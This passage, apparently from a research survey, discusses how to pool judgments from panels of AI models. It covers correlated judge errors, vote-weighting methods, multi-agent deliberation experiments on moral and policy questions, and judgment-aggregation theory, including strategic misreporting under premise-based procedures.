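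The last row comes from simulations in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors but voted independently. Kohli let those patterns vary with an item's difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about it, but this explained only 7 per cent of the gap on MNLI. If the judges had erred independently at their average rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 of the MNLI items and all wrong on almost none, but they were all right on 290 and all wrong on 51. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

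Choosing judges from different developers did little to help. Pairs from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Rewording the instructions barely changed the effective size, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Dropping any one of six judges made the panel more accurate on MNLI, much as dropping judges would help the second invented panel.

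Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35 per cent of people had given the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the effective size was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people have an effective size of four to six, but comparing them with the models favours people, because human votes defined the correct labels. The nine models are well behind the current frontier, and newer ones may share fewer errors or more.

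#### Reweighting the votes

Kohli then tried to close the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. One method, Dawid–Skene, infers each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. Another weights each judge's vote by the judge's accuracy on items with known answers. The best result from either method was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 88.7 to 89.5 per cent, closing about 11 per cent of the 7.6-point gap.

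On MNLI the judges' accuracies ranged from 64 to 72 per cent, so close together that weighting votes by accuracy could never let a smaller group of judges outvote a larger one. The weights could change the result only on the panel's 11 ties. A third method uses the correlations between judges to give less weight to those that duplicate others. It closed 20.6 per cent of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel 2.5 points less accurate on AlphaNLI. Kohli leaves this method out of the 11 per cent figure because the method is unstable.

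At least one judge gave the correct label on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items, though some of those labels were probably lucky guesses, since there were only three options. Fixed weights gave no way to tell which judge was right on a given item. Kohli concludes more broadly that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel, but the data support only the claim about fixed weights.

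### Looking beyond the vote count

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, are more optimistic about weights. If a judge picks the right one of K options with probability x, their rule gives it the weight

w = log((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

With two options, a judge that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.4, so one judge of the first kind can outvote five of the second. Ai and colleagues prove that no rule is more accurate than this weighting if the judges' votes are independent once the right answer is fixed.

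The rule needs each judge's accuracy, which developers often don't know, so Ai and colleagues estimate it from how often the judges agree. For two options and independent errors, judges with accuracies x and y agree with a probability A that satisfies

2A − 1 = (2x − 1)(2y − 1)

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions and make errors independently. If the first and second agree 74 per cent of the time, the first and third 66 per cent, and the second and third 62 per cent, then their accuracies must be 90, 80 and 70 per cent respectively, assuming each is right more than half the time. This calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

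With four models, the estimated weights beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on three datasets. They also beat the best single model on two of them, but on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the best single model scored 91.0 per cent and the weights scored 90.4. The gain over majority voting was larger on the MMLU questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, with accuracy rising from 17 to 25 per cent.

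The estimates are least trustworthy when judges share mistakes, because shared mistakes make the judges agree more often and the equation then overestimates their accuracy. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to dependent votes, and their weighted vote still beat majority voting when they added a weaker model from each of the four families. But the larger panel was less accurate than the original four under every method and on all three datasets. On MMLU, the weighted vote fell from 90.4 to at most 88.6 per cent. If the votes had been independent and the weights correct, extra judges could not have lowered the expected accuracy.

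A developer can also examine the judges' reasoning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built AgentAuditor, a system that splits each agent's solution into steps and merges matching steps into a tree. Where the solutions diverge, an auditor model compares the next few steps on each branch and chooses one. On four tests of mathematics and general knowledge, AgentAuditor was about 3.2 points more accurate on average than majority voting. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the auditor recovered the right answer 65 per cent of the time on school mathematics problems and 82 per cent on competition problems.

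The agents were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and some had exchanged messages before answering, so this is not a clean test of separate votes. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on problems with known answers, which moral questions rarely have. In judgment aggregation terms, which Yang and colleagues do not use, AgentAuditor moves the decision from the conclusion to the disputed premises. The auditor decides those premises itself instead of putting them to a vote, so the result depends on one model's competence.

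### Judges near chance

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested that competence on a task with no objective answer, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores matched these choices an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60 per cent of the time, and the weakest about 41 per cent. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

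Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released after Fable 5, scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

By the jury theorem, a majority vote of nine independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time would be right 73 per cent of the time, still less often than the researchers. If each judge were right 45 per cent of the time, the majority would be right only 38 per cent of the time.

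The models' judgments were probably not independent here either, because the models shared a bias. Judges were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its original question, but the models did so anyway when both proposals came from the same question. Removing the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69 per cent accuracy on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. A larger panel of models with the same bias would repeat the error.

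A low score on TASTE means disagreement with particular researchers, whose own preferences matched only 53 per cent of the time before discussion and filtering. Baig and colleagues traced 23 per cent of the disagreements to different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalize. Another 21 per cent arose because researchers valued or combined a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty differently. These disagreements are about premises and how to draw a conclusion from them, but the benchmark records only the conclusion.

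A reader of the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected in a comment that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Fable 5's results give the objection some support, because its accuracy rose from 48 per cent at the lowest reasoning effort to 60 per cent at the highest.

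Models do much better at research decisions when experiments reveal the answer. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems and drew conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half as much computation. TASTE did not include Opus 5.5, so the two results come from different models, but they suggest that skill on tasks with measurable results is poor evidence of good judgment on tasks without them.

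### Questions with no answer key

*EigenBench* measures how well models follow a constitution on matters where reasonable judges may disagree. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2026), in *EigenBench*, have each model judge the others' responses to many scenarios, then combine the judgments with EigenTrust, an algorithm that gives more influence to judges that other trusted judges rate highly. In its basic form, the weights satisfy

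tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢcᵢⱼ

where tⱼ is model j's weight and cᵢⱼ is the share of judge i's credit that goes to model j.

Suppose models A and B interpret the constitution one way and C interprets it another. A and B each give 70 per cent of their credit to the other and 30 per cent to C, while C divides its credit equally between them. The resulting weights are about 38 per cent each for A and B and 23 per cent for C. C has less influence because neither other model shares its interpretation, and the weights would be the same even if C's interpretation were better.

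Chang and colleagues found that EigenBench's judgments closely matched those of human evaluators. EigenBench also recovered the models' ranking on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, without using the answers. The GPQA result shows that peer judgments can track ability when the task measures it. For values, the relevant evidence is the comparison with human evaluators, which supports a claim about what people think. This is a weaker claim than one about what is right.

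*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled the moral judgments of eight models on 42,501 everyday dilemmas from an online forum. Each model scored each dilemma from 0 to 1 for how acceptable the behaviour was under five approaches: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense. The method assumes that each dilemma has a hidden yes-or-no label under each approach. It alternates between estimating those labels from the scores and estimating each model's reliability from the labels, until the estimates stabilise. Models whose scores separate the two labels sharply and consistently get more weight.

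The formula multiplies the evidence from all eight models as if their scores were independent once the label is fixed. Suppose both labels are equally likely beforehand and each model's score is twice as likely if the behaviour is acceptable as if it is not. Eight independent scores then give a probability of 2⁸/(2⁸ + 1), or 99.6 per cent, that the behaviour is acceptable. If the eight scores carry only as much information as two independent ones, the probability is 2²/(2² + 1), or 80 per cent. Nobody has measured the effective size of this panel, and it would be difficult to do because Kohli's method counts errors, which requires correct labels.

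Yuan and colleagues aim for a coherent pooled judgment and don't claim that it is correct, on the grounds that social dilemmas seldom have objectively right answers. Agreement among models shows that a verdict doesn't depend on which of those models a developer uses. The agreement may reflect a widely shared human view, but it may equally come from similar training data. It also doesn't show that the models reached the verdict for the same reasons.

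One way to get more varied judgments is to train agents to emphasize different values. Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-Agent System and Combinatorial Fusion*, trained five agents to emphasize authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity respectively, then combined individual moral claims from their answers. The combined answers resembled human-revised answers more closely than any one agent's. But the system had used those same human answers to select the best combination, so the test overstates how well it would do on a new question.

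Yuan and colleagues instead retrain models that stray far from the consensus. They want to separate plausible dissent from misunderstanding, but they select models for retraining by their disagreement with the consensus, which dissent and misunderstanding would both produce. They also suggest that if retraining succeeds, the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge, but a model can learn a coherent prejudice just as well. Once a dissenting model has learned to match the others, its vote adds less independent information to the next panel.

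## What does discussion among AI agents do to their value judgments?

Judges who vote separately cannot correct one another's mistakes, so many developers let AI agents exchange arguments before deciding. Theorists of democracy have suggested that discussing value judgments might also prevent majorities from contradicting themselves, even if people remain divided over the verdict.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

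Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, argued that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, built on such arguments to reconcile voting theory and its impossibility theorems with the ideal of deciding by public reasoning. For judgments, the corresponding pattern is unidimensional alignment, in which the evaluators can be ordered along a line, for instance from most permissive to most cautious.

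The original three evaluators cannot form such a line. But suppose discussion convinces evaluator 3, who already doubted the user's need, that answering would also do harm.

| | p: legitimate need | q: little harm | r: should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator 3 | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

The majority's judgments are now consistent, although the evaluators disagree as much as before. The number of propositions on which two evaluators differ, summed over all pairs, is six before and after the change.

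List distinguishes substantive agreement, about what to choose, from "meta-level" agreement, about how to think of the choice. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, explain how discussion could produce meta-level agreement on energy policy. People first come to see the issue as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then place the options on that scale, with coal cheap and dirty, wind clean and expensive, and gas in between. Each person picks a favourite and ranks the other options by their distance from it. Nobody who does this ranks gas last, which is enough to rule out a cycle.

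List and colleagues tested the idea with data on 13 issues from nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public answers the same survey before and after reading balanced briefing material and spending a weekend in moderated discussion. The share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points on obscure issues such as electricity policy, but did not rise on three prominent ones, including the future of the British monarchy. Agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues, so it does not fully explain why more rankings fitted a single line.

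The increase was 15 points among the participants who knew most at the end and 5 points among the rest. This suggests that people learned something rather than simply copying political leaders, though better-informed people may differ in other ways. The polls also collected rankings of policies, not judgments on linked reasons and conclusions.

#### Changing one judgment at a time

*Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) describes a limit on what discussion can do. List treats discussion as a function that turns everyone's rankings beforehand into their rankings afterwards. With more than two options, nobody changes their mind if the function meets five conditions: it accepts any starting rankings, leaves everyone with a proper ranking, preserves unanimous rankings, gives each person's own starting view at least some influence, and makes people's final views on any two options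 depend only on the group's earlier views on those two. List reports that a version of this theorem holds for judgments.

Independence causes trouble in discussion as well. If each evaluator in the original example deferred to the majority on every proposition separately, all three would accept p and q but reject r. Each evaluator would then hold the contradiction that was previously found only in the group's judgments. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) models simulated agents that revise linked beliefs in response to one another, and finds that an agent can come to hold an inconsistent theory.

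*Iterative Judgment Aggregation* (2016) proposes a more orderly process, in which agents revise whole judgment sets and may move only along a shortest path towards another agent. Suppose that each step changes one judgment and must leave the agent consistent. Evaluators 2 and 3 could then meet halfway, both judging that the user has no legitimate need, the harm is more than little and the assistant should refuse. The majority view would be consistent, but no evaluator would have held it at the start.

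### From private answers to a group decision

Discussions among AI agents usually follow three steps, which Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, describe in outline.

1. *Private answers.* Each agent answers the question without seeing the others' answers. Developers often give each agent a persona, such as an expert in a particular field.
2. *Exchange.* Each agent receives the question again, together with the other agents' latest responses, and may revise its own. This step repeats for several rounds.
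3. *Decision.* Under a consensus protocol, the agents continue until enough of them endorse one answer. Under a voting protocol, they talk for a fixed number of rounds and then vote. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, also tested a judge protocol, in which one agent picks the final answer.

All three ways of deciding resemble the conclusion-based procedure in judgment aggregation, although these works do not use that field's terms. Reasons can influence the agents during the discussion, but the group never takes a position on the reasons themselves.

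*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting and three consensus protocols, using three agents that ran on the same small Llama 3 model. Voting was 13.2 percentage points more accurate on average across three reasoning tasks, and consensus was 2.8 points more accurate across three tests of knowledge. Nearly all of voting's advantage came from murder mysteries (55 per cent for voting against 28 for consensus) and reading comprehension (57 against 44). The two kinds of protocol did equally well on the third reasoning task. One voting method, in which agents could approve as many answers as they liked, failed to produce a decision 59 per cent of the time because agents often approved everything.

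When Nguyen and colleagues asked agents whether legal claims followed from Japanese statutes, however, the better protocol depended on the model.

| Model | Consensus | Voting | Best method without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 88.6% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.5% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5% | 68.5% | 73.1% |

Consensus worked better than voting for the two larger models but worse for the two smaller ones. Discussion beat the best alternative for only two of the four models. The tests contained 264 questions in all, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence.

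Both studies found that adding agents raised accuracy slightly, while adding rounds of discussion lowered it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline to agents that repeat and endorse one another's mistakes. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which left out frontier models, found even worse results for discussion. On the questions where models disagreed most, and where discussion should have helped most, its baseline scored 71.3 per cent and one of its deliberation protocols scored 15.1 per cent.

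These comparisons all score answers against an answer key. If a question has a correct answer, agreement on it is a success however the agents got there. On a contested moral question, a developer may want to know which values lead to which verdicts, and quick agreement can hide this.

### Experiments on contested questions

#### Five models and 1,000 dilemmas

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models from different developers 1,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must harm one of two groups. The models first voted privately. If they disagreed, they saw all the votes and reasons and argued until they were unanimous or had completed five rounds.

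The models agreed on 36 per cent of the dilemmas at the start and 95 per cent by the end. Most of the increase came from models in the minority switching to the majority's view. With other factors held constant, the odds that a model changed its vote were about 27 times as high if it started in the minority.

Todorov and colleagues then compared the votes with human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions. They calculated how much each attribute, such as being human rather than an animal, raised the chance of being spared. The average gap between the models and the public grew from 0.209 in the private votes to 0.315 in the group decisions, although the gaps for age and gender narrowed. Before discussion, the models' preference for humans over animals ranged from 0.14 to 1.00, where 1 means always sparing the humans. Afterwards it ranged from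 0.95 to 1.00, well above the public's preference.

Discussion may not be the main cause of the wider gap. Todorov and colleagues compared the group decisions with the 5,000 individual votes, not with the majority decisions those votes would have produced. Majority voting alone makes a tendency more extreme. If five models each independently spare the humans 80 per cent of the time, their majority does so 94 per cent of the time. The experiment shows more clearly that discussion made the models vote alike.

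Todorov and colleagues decline to call the group decisions morally worse, because the dilemmas have no agreed answers. The human choices also came from people who decided alone and might have changed their minds after a discussion too.

#### Disappearing facts

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked agents' reasons as well as their verdicts. Their cases were 1,044 public issues from news articles and 710 personal disputes from an online forum. Human raters had disagreed about the personal disputes. The researchers split the background to each case into short facts, gave each agent some of the facts and a yes-or-no position, and let the agents discuss the case for three rounds. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5.

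As the agents' positions converged, the groups lost between 22 and 72 per cent of the facts that mattered to the judgment, depending on the model, the type of case and which agents could communicate. On news issues, groups of GPT-4.1 agents lost 68 per cent of these facts when every agent could see all the others' responses. GPT-4.1 agents that wrote three rounds without interacting lost only 19 per cent, so most of the loss came from the interaction. In judgment aggregation terms, the agents reached a shared conclusion but dropped many of the premises, so a developer who wanted to pool those premises afterwards would not find them in the agents' answers.

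In 59 to 76 per cent of cases, the final majority matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. A coin toss would match half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the model's own leaning had a clear but limited influence on the majority.

Wan and colleagues also ran a test on uncontroversial disputes that a single model, given all the facts, had judged correctly. After discussion, the group judged 19.2 per cent of them wrongly. The test left out every dispute the single model had misjudged, so it could not show whether discussion would have helped in those cases. The result shows that discussion can spoil a correct judgment, but not that groups are less accurate overall.

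#### AI groups and citizens' assemblies

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compares AI discussion with human deliberation more directly. Groups of five agents discussed 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had considered. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent rated a list of considerations and ranked policies before and after the discussion, as the human participants had done. The 1,980 runs included a control condition without discussion.

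Before discussion, the average distance between two agents' survey answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 for two people. In groups that mixed models from different developers, the average was about 9.5. Discussion reduced the distance between people by 1.21 but increased the distance between agents by 0.26 to 0.37. Both changes are small compared with the initial difference between people and agents.

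Flechtner also measured something close to meta-level agreement. For each pair of participants, let c be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and d the correlation between their policy rankings. The *Deliberative Reason Index* is

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |c − d| over all pairs)

If two people differ widely in both their reasons and their policies, with c and d both at 0.2, they add nothing to the average gap. If they have similar reasons but different policies, with c at 0.9 and d at 0.2, they add a gap of 0.7. A group therefore scores higher on the index when its members disagree about policies only as much as they disagree about reasons.

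Human deliberation raised the index by about 0.099. Discussion among agents raised it by about 0.029 when the instructions spelled out the norms of good deliberation, but this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest gain was on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, while the index fell on more ethically charged topics, such as a policy on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. The agents' discussions still scored about as well as human ones for respect, justification and engagement, so a civil and well-argued transcript is poor evidence that the group's reasoning has improved.

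In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents value profiles based on real participants' survey answers. This raised the initial distance to 27.7, more than in the human groups, but the index still did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations, but their policy rankings did not get closer. In human groups, agreement on policies had grown more. Flechtner concludes that the agents fitted their reasons to their conclusions. The agents may instead have picked up one another's considerations without applying them to the policies.

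#### Different models for different values

Disagreement survived better in Sela (2026), *Preserving Disagreement*, a study of 120 deliberations about child welfare and housing. Three agents debated three policies, and seven evaluators then read the debate and ranked the policies. Each evaluator was told to judge from a perspective such as security, pragmatism or simplicity, though three shared the security perspective. The evaluators never saw one another's views.

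According to Sela's concentration scores, an average of 5.6 of the seven evaluators chose the most popular child welfare policy when all the agents ran on the same small model. The average fell to 4.5 when the evaluators ran on seven different small models. On housing, the same change lowered the average from 4.5 to 3.4.

Votes can be widely spread even when evaluators don't represent their assigned values. If seven evaluators chose among three policies at random, the most popular policy would get 3.7 votes on average, more than the top policy got in the mixed housing groups. Sela therefore asked Claude Sonnet 4 to score how well each evaluator's reasoning fitted its perspective. In pairs of perspectives that should conflict in theory, both evaluators reasoned faithfully about half the time.

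Giving the more faithful evaluators more weight made the result less concentrated in the child welfare case but, if anything, more concentrated in the housing case, where the two highest-scoring perspectives usually favoured the same policy. Weighting votes by reasoning quality can thus reduce the variety of views that a developer wanted to preserve.

### Why some groups converge and others do not

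The four experiments differ in where the initial disagreement came from and whether the agents had to confront it.

| Study | Source of disagreement | Contact between those who decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todorov and colleagues | Different models | Up to five rounds, ending at unanimity | Unanimity rose from 36% to 95% |
| Wan and colleagues | Assigned facts and positions | Three rounds | Positions converged |
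| Flechtner | Little, except in the persona pilot | Two rounds | Survey answers stayed close together |
| Sela | Assigned values and different models | None | Votes stayed spread out |

Flechtner's agents mostly had identical instructions and started close to agreement, so discussion could not reduce their disagreement by much. They also didn't have to reach a joint decision. Wan and colleagues assigned agents positions that the underlying model might not have chosen, and many agents moved back towards the model's usual answer. The studies also used different measures, and agents can come to cast the same yes-or-no vote while still rating dozens of considerations differently.

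Using different models seems to create disagreement, but discussion can still reduce it. Sela's evaluators, which used different models, stayed divided, but they never talked to one another. When earlier versions of the system showed evaluators one another's criticisms, the evaluators often switched to whichever policy nobody had criticized. Todorov and colleagues also mixed models, and most of the disagreement was gone after a few rounds. Sela used models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so stronger models may be less easily swayed.

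Mixing models may not do much to preserve facts either. Wan and colleagues found that a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 per cent of the important facts on news issues, compared with 36 per cent for a group of three GPT versions. But fully connected groups using a single model kept 32 per cent with GPT-4.1, 65 per cent with Gemini 3 and 72 per cent with Qwen 3.5, an average of 56. The mixed group's advantage may therefore come mostly from including models that lose fewer facts. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but made little difference to how many facts were preserved.

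Training may improve how models handle disagreement. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) reports that a model trained through deliberation among agents resolved value conflicts better than the original model. This result is compatible with the other findings because the study rewards agents for resolving a conflict, whereas Sela treats premature agreement as a failure.

If discussion leads all members of a group to the same consistent judgments, the discursive dilemma disappears, because the group cannot contradict itself. But Miller's argument did not require this substantive agreement. The Deliberative Polls aimed at neither consensus nor division, and participants gave their final answers individually. A developer can similarly record each agent's judgments before and after the discussion instead of keeping only the group's decision.

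### Recording the arguments

Another way to keep reasons from disappearing is to store them outside the conversation. In Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), *ARGORA*, several AI experts propose answers and give arguments that support or attack them. The system arranges these in a tree, with the proposed answer m at the root. A central model, the orchestrator, gives each argument an initial score between 0 and 1, and a formula then adjusts each score according to the arguments for and against it. The effect of an argument x on the answer is

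Δ(x) = σ(m) − σ₋ₓ(m)

where σ(m) is the answer's final strength and σ₋ₓ(m) is its strength after the system cuts the link from x and recalculates. If the proposal to answer a user's request has a strength of 0.7, and cutting the argument about legitimate need lowers it to 0.4, that argument contributes 0.3.

Jin and colleagues report that when the experts initially disagreed, ARGORA corrected more errors than it introduced. Its tree also lets a user see which argument decided the answer and whether the answer would change without that argument. But the orchestrator alone sets the initial scores, so the system records the premises without pooling the experts' judgments on them.

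The agents could also vote on each argument. However, Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014) proved in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* that adopting the most popular judgment on each argument can give an irrational result, as in the discursive dilemma. For example, if the lack of a legitimate need and the risk of harm count as objections to answering, a majority of the original three evaluators rejects each objection, but a majority also rejects the proposal to answer. The premise-based procedure would avoid this problem here too.

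No experiment seems to have directly tested whether discussion makes an AI group's collective judgments more or less logically consistent. Flechtner's index measures how similar people's reasons and policies are, so two agents with the same contradictory views would get a perfect score. A direct test could ask agents for separate judgments on need, harm and whether to answer, before and after discussion, and count how often the majority judgments contradict the shared rule. It would need a control group that answers twice without discussion. It would also need to count contradictions within each agent's own judgments, because discussion could make the group consistent by bringing its members into agreement, or it could make the members themselves inconsistent.

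## Can a participant gain by reporting false judgments?

The procedures described so far treat the evaluators' reports as truthful. But under the premise-based procedure, evaluator 3 has a reason to lie. She opposes answering because she thinks the user has no legitimate need, although she accepts q, the premise that answering would do little harm. If she falsely rejects q, she gets the refusal she wants.

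| Evaluator 3's report | Votes for p (legitimate need) | Votes for q (little harm) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: rejects p, accepts q | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | answer |
| False: rejects both | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | refuse |

Evaluator 2 could do the same by falsely rejecting p. Under the conclusion-based procedure, neither can gain by lying, because they vote only on r and already vote against it.

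### Opportunities and motives

Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate a rule from the motive for doing so. A rule is *manipulable* if, in some profile, the group's verdict on a proposition differs from an evaluator's true judgment when she reports honestly but would match it if she submitted a different judgment set. Evaluator 3 can change the verdict on r by misreporting, so the premise-based procedure is manipulable whether or not she cares about r.

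A rule is *strategy-proof* if no participant can get a result she prefers by reporting false judgments. Whether a rule is strategy-proof depends on what participants want, which cannot be inferred from their judgments alone. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming. She wants the group to reject this claim if accepting it would raise her taxes. Even a rule that made her dictator would not be strategy-proof, because she would misreport her belief.

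Dietrich and List prove that if people want the group to share their judgments, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is not manipulable. Wanting this means that each person likes one collective judgment set at least as much as another whenever it agrees with her on every proposition where the other does. If people care about only some of the propositions, the rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is not manipulable on those.

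### When lying never helps

Dietrich and List's central theorem is that a rule with universal domain is non-manipulable if and only if it is independent and monotonic.

Suppose a rule is independent and monotonic, and the group rejects a proposition that an evaluator accepts. If her false report still accepts the proposition, the votes on it stay the same, so by independence the group still rejects it. If her false report rejects the proposition, it loses a supporter, which cannot make the group accept it under a monotonic rule. The same reasoning applies when the group accepts a proposition she rejects.

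Suppose a rule is not monotonic, so that in some profile the group accepts a proposition but would drop it if one more evaluator supported it. That evaluator rejects the proposition, so she can make the group drop it by pretending to accept it.

If a rule is not independent, two profiles can contain the same votes on a proposition but produce different group judgments on it. Replacing one evaluator's judgment set at a time turns the first profile into the second. At some step, the group's judgment on the proposition changes even though the evaluator whose set was replaced votes the same way on it before and after. The group therefore disagrees with her either before or after that step. If her honest judgment set is the one that produces the disagreement, she can gain by submitting the other, which makes the group agree with her on the proposition.

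Majority voting on every proposition is therefore strategy-proof for people who want the group to share their judgments, and so is any supermajority rule. But majority voting can produce contradictions, and supermajority rules can leave questions open. If the group's judgments must be consistent and complete, the impossibility theorems apply. Dietrich and List prove that on a totally blocked agenda, only dictatorships are non-manipulable if the rule must also work for every profile and be *responsive*. Under a responsive rule, the group accepts each proposition in some profiles and rejects it in others, unless logic alone settles it.

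This is the counterpart of a result about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. If a voting rule accepts any rankings, always picks one winner and can elect at least three different candidates, it either is a dictatorship or sometimes rewards insincere voting.

Groups can avoid the theorem's conclusion in some of the same ways that they avoid contradictions. If the evaluators' employer fixes the rule linking p, q and r, the evaluators can still use the veto rule, which accepts any of the three only if every evaluator accepts it. The veto rule is independent and monotonic, so nobody can gain by lying.

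Majority voting is also safe from this kind of manipulation when the evaluators can be placed along a line, but a false report can still make the group's judgments inconsistent. Of the five evaluators ordered from cautious to permissive, B accepts p and rejects q and r. If she instead reports that there is no legitimate need but little harm, p and q each pass by three votes to two while r fails. This outcome is no closer to her view on any proposition, but it would suit someone who benefits from deadlock.

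The distance-based rule is not independent, so evaluators can sometimes gain by lying. With the original three evaluators, it produces a three-way tie. If a chair breaks the tie in favour of answering, evaluator 3 can falsely reject q, which makes the majority judgments consistent and leads to a refusal.

### Caring about reasons or outcomes

Whether evaluator 3 reports a false judgment under the premise-based procedure depends on what she cares about. Dietrich and List call a person *outcome-oriented* if she cares only whether the group shares her judgment on the conclusion, and *reason-oriented* if she cares only whether it shares her judgments on the premises.

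The premise-based procedure is strategy-proof for reason-oriented people because it decides each premise by simple majority vote, which is independent and monotonic. If evaluator 3 is reason-oriented and lies about q, she loses the group's agreement on harm and gains nothing on need. A person might reasonably be reason-oriented if the group's findings will serve as precedents.

An outcome-oriented evaluator does best to accept every premise if she wants the assistant to answer, and to reject every premise if she wants it to refuse. Accepting a premise can never change the verdict from "answer" to "refuse", and rejecting one can never change it from "refuse" to "answer". So however the others vote, this strategy is never worse than another and is sometimes better. When all three evaluators follow it, the votes change as follows:

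| | Honest p | Honest q | Reported p | Reported q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluator 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Evaluator 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | no |

The panel now refuses, as it would under the conclusion-based procedure, because each person votes on every premise as she would vote on the conclusion, r. Each premise therefore receives as many votes as r would. Dietrich and List prove that for outcome-oriented people the two procedures have equilibria with the same verdict. This holds for any number of premises, and also when a single premise is enough for the conclusion.

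Such lying can spare a group from a verdict that nobody wants. The three employees who each rejected a different reason for buying the safety device would, if outcome-oriented, all vote against every reason, and the group would keep its pay rise. But lying deprives the panel of the accurate record of reasons that the premise-based procedure was meant to provide. The panel would record that the user had no legitimate need and that answering would do more than little harm, although an honest majority rejects both claims. The conclusion-based procedure would record no reasons, which would be less misleading for anyone who later treats the record as a precedent.

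Large panels can gain accuracy by voting on premises instead of the conclusion. This gain also disappears when evaluators are outcome-oriented, because they reach the correct verdict only as often as if they had voted on the conclusion.

Advocates of deliberative democracy often expect discussion to make people reason-oriented, while economists usually assume that people care about outcomes. Dietrich and List regard this disagreement as an empirical question. Bonnefon found that people favour whichever procedure helps the employee, even when they have no stake in the decision, which gives some support to the economists' assumption.

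### How hard is it to find a useful lie?

When a conclusion requires every premise, a participant who wants it rejected can simply reject them all. When the premises and conclusion are linked in more complicated ways, the participant may have to search for a lie that works. Endriss and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a lie exists under the premise-based procedure is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

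They assume that an evaluator wants to minimize the Hamming distance between the group's judgments and her own. By that measure, evaluator 3 gains nothing by lying in the opening example, because the group disagrees with her about p and r if she is honest and about p and q if she lies. She would gain if r appeared on the agenda in two equivalent wordings, because lying would then reduce the disagreements from three to two. The proof also relies on putting equivalent wordings on the agenda.

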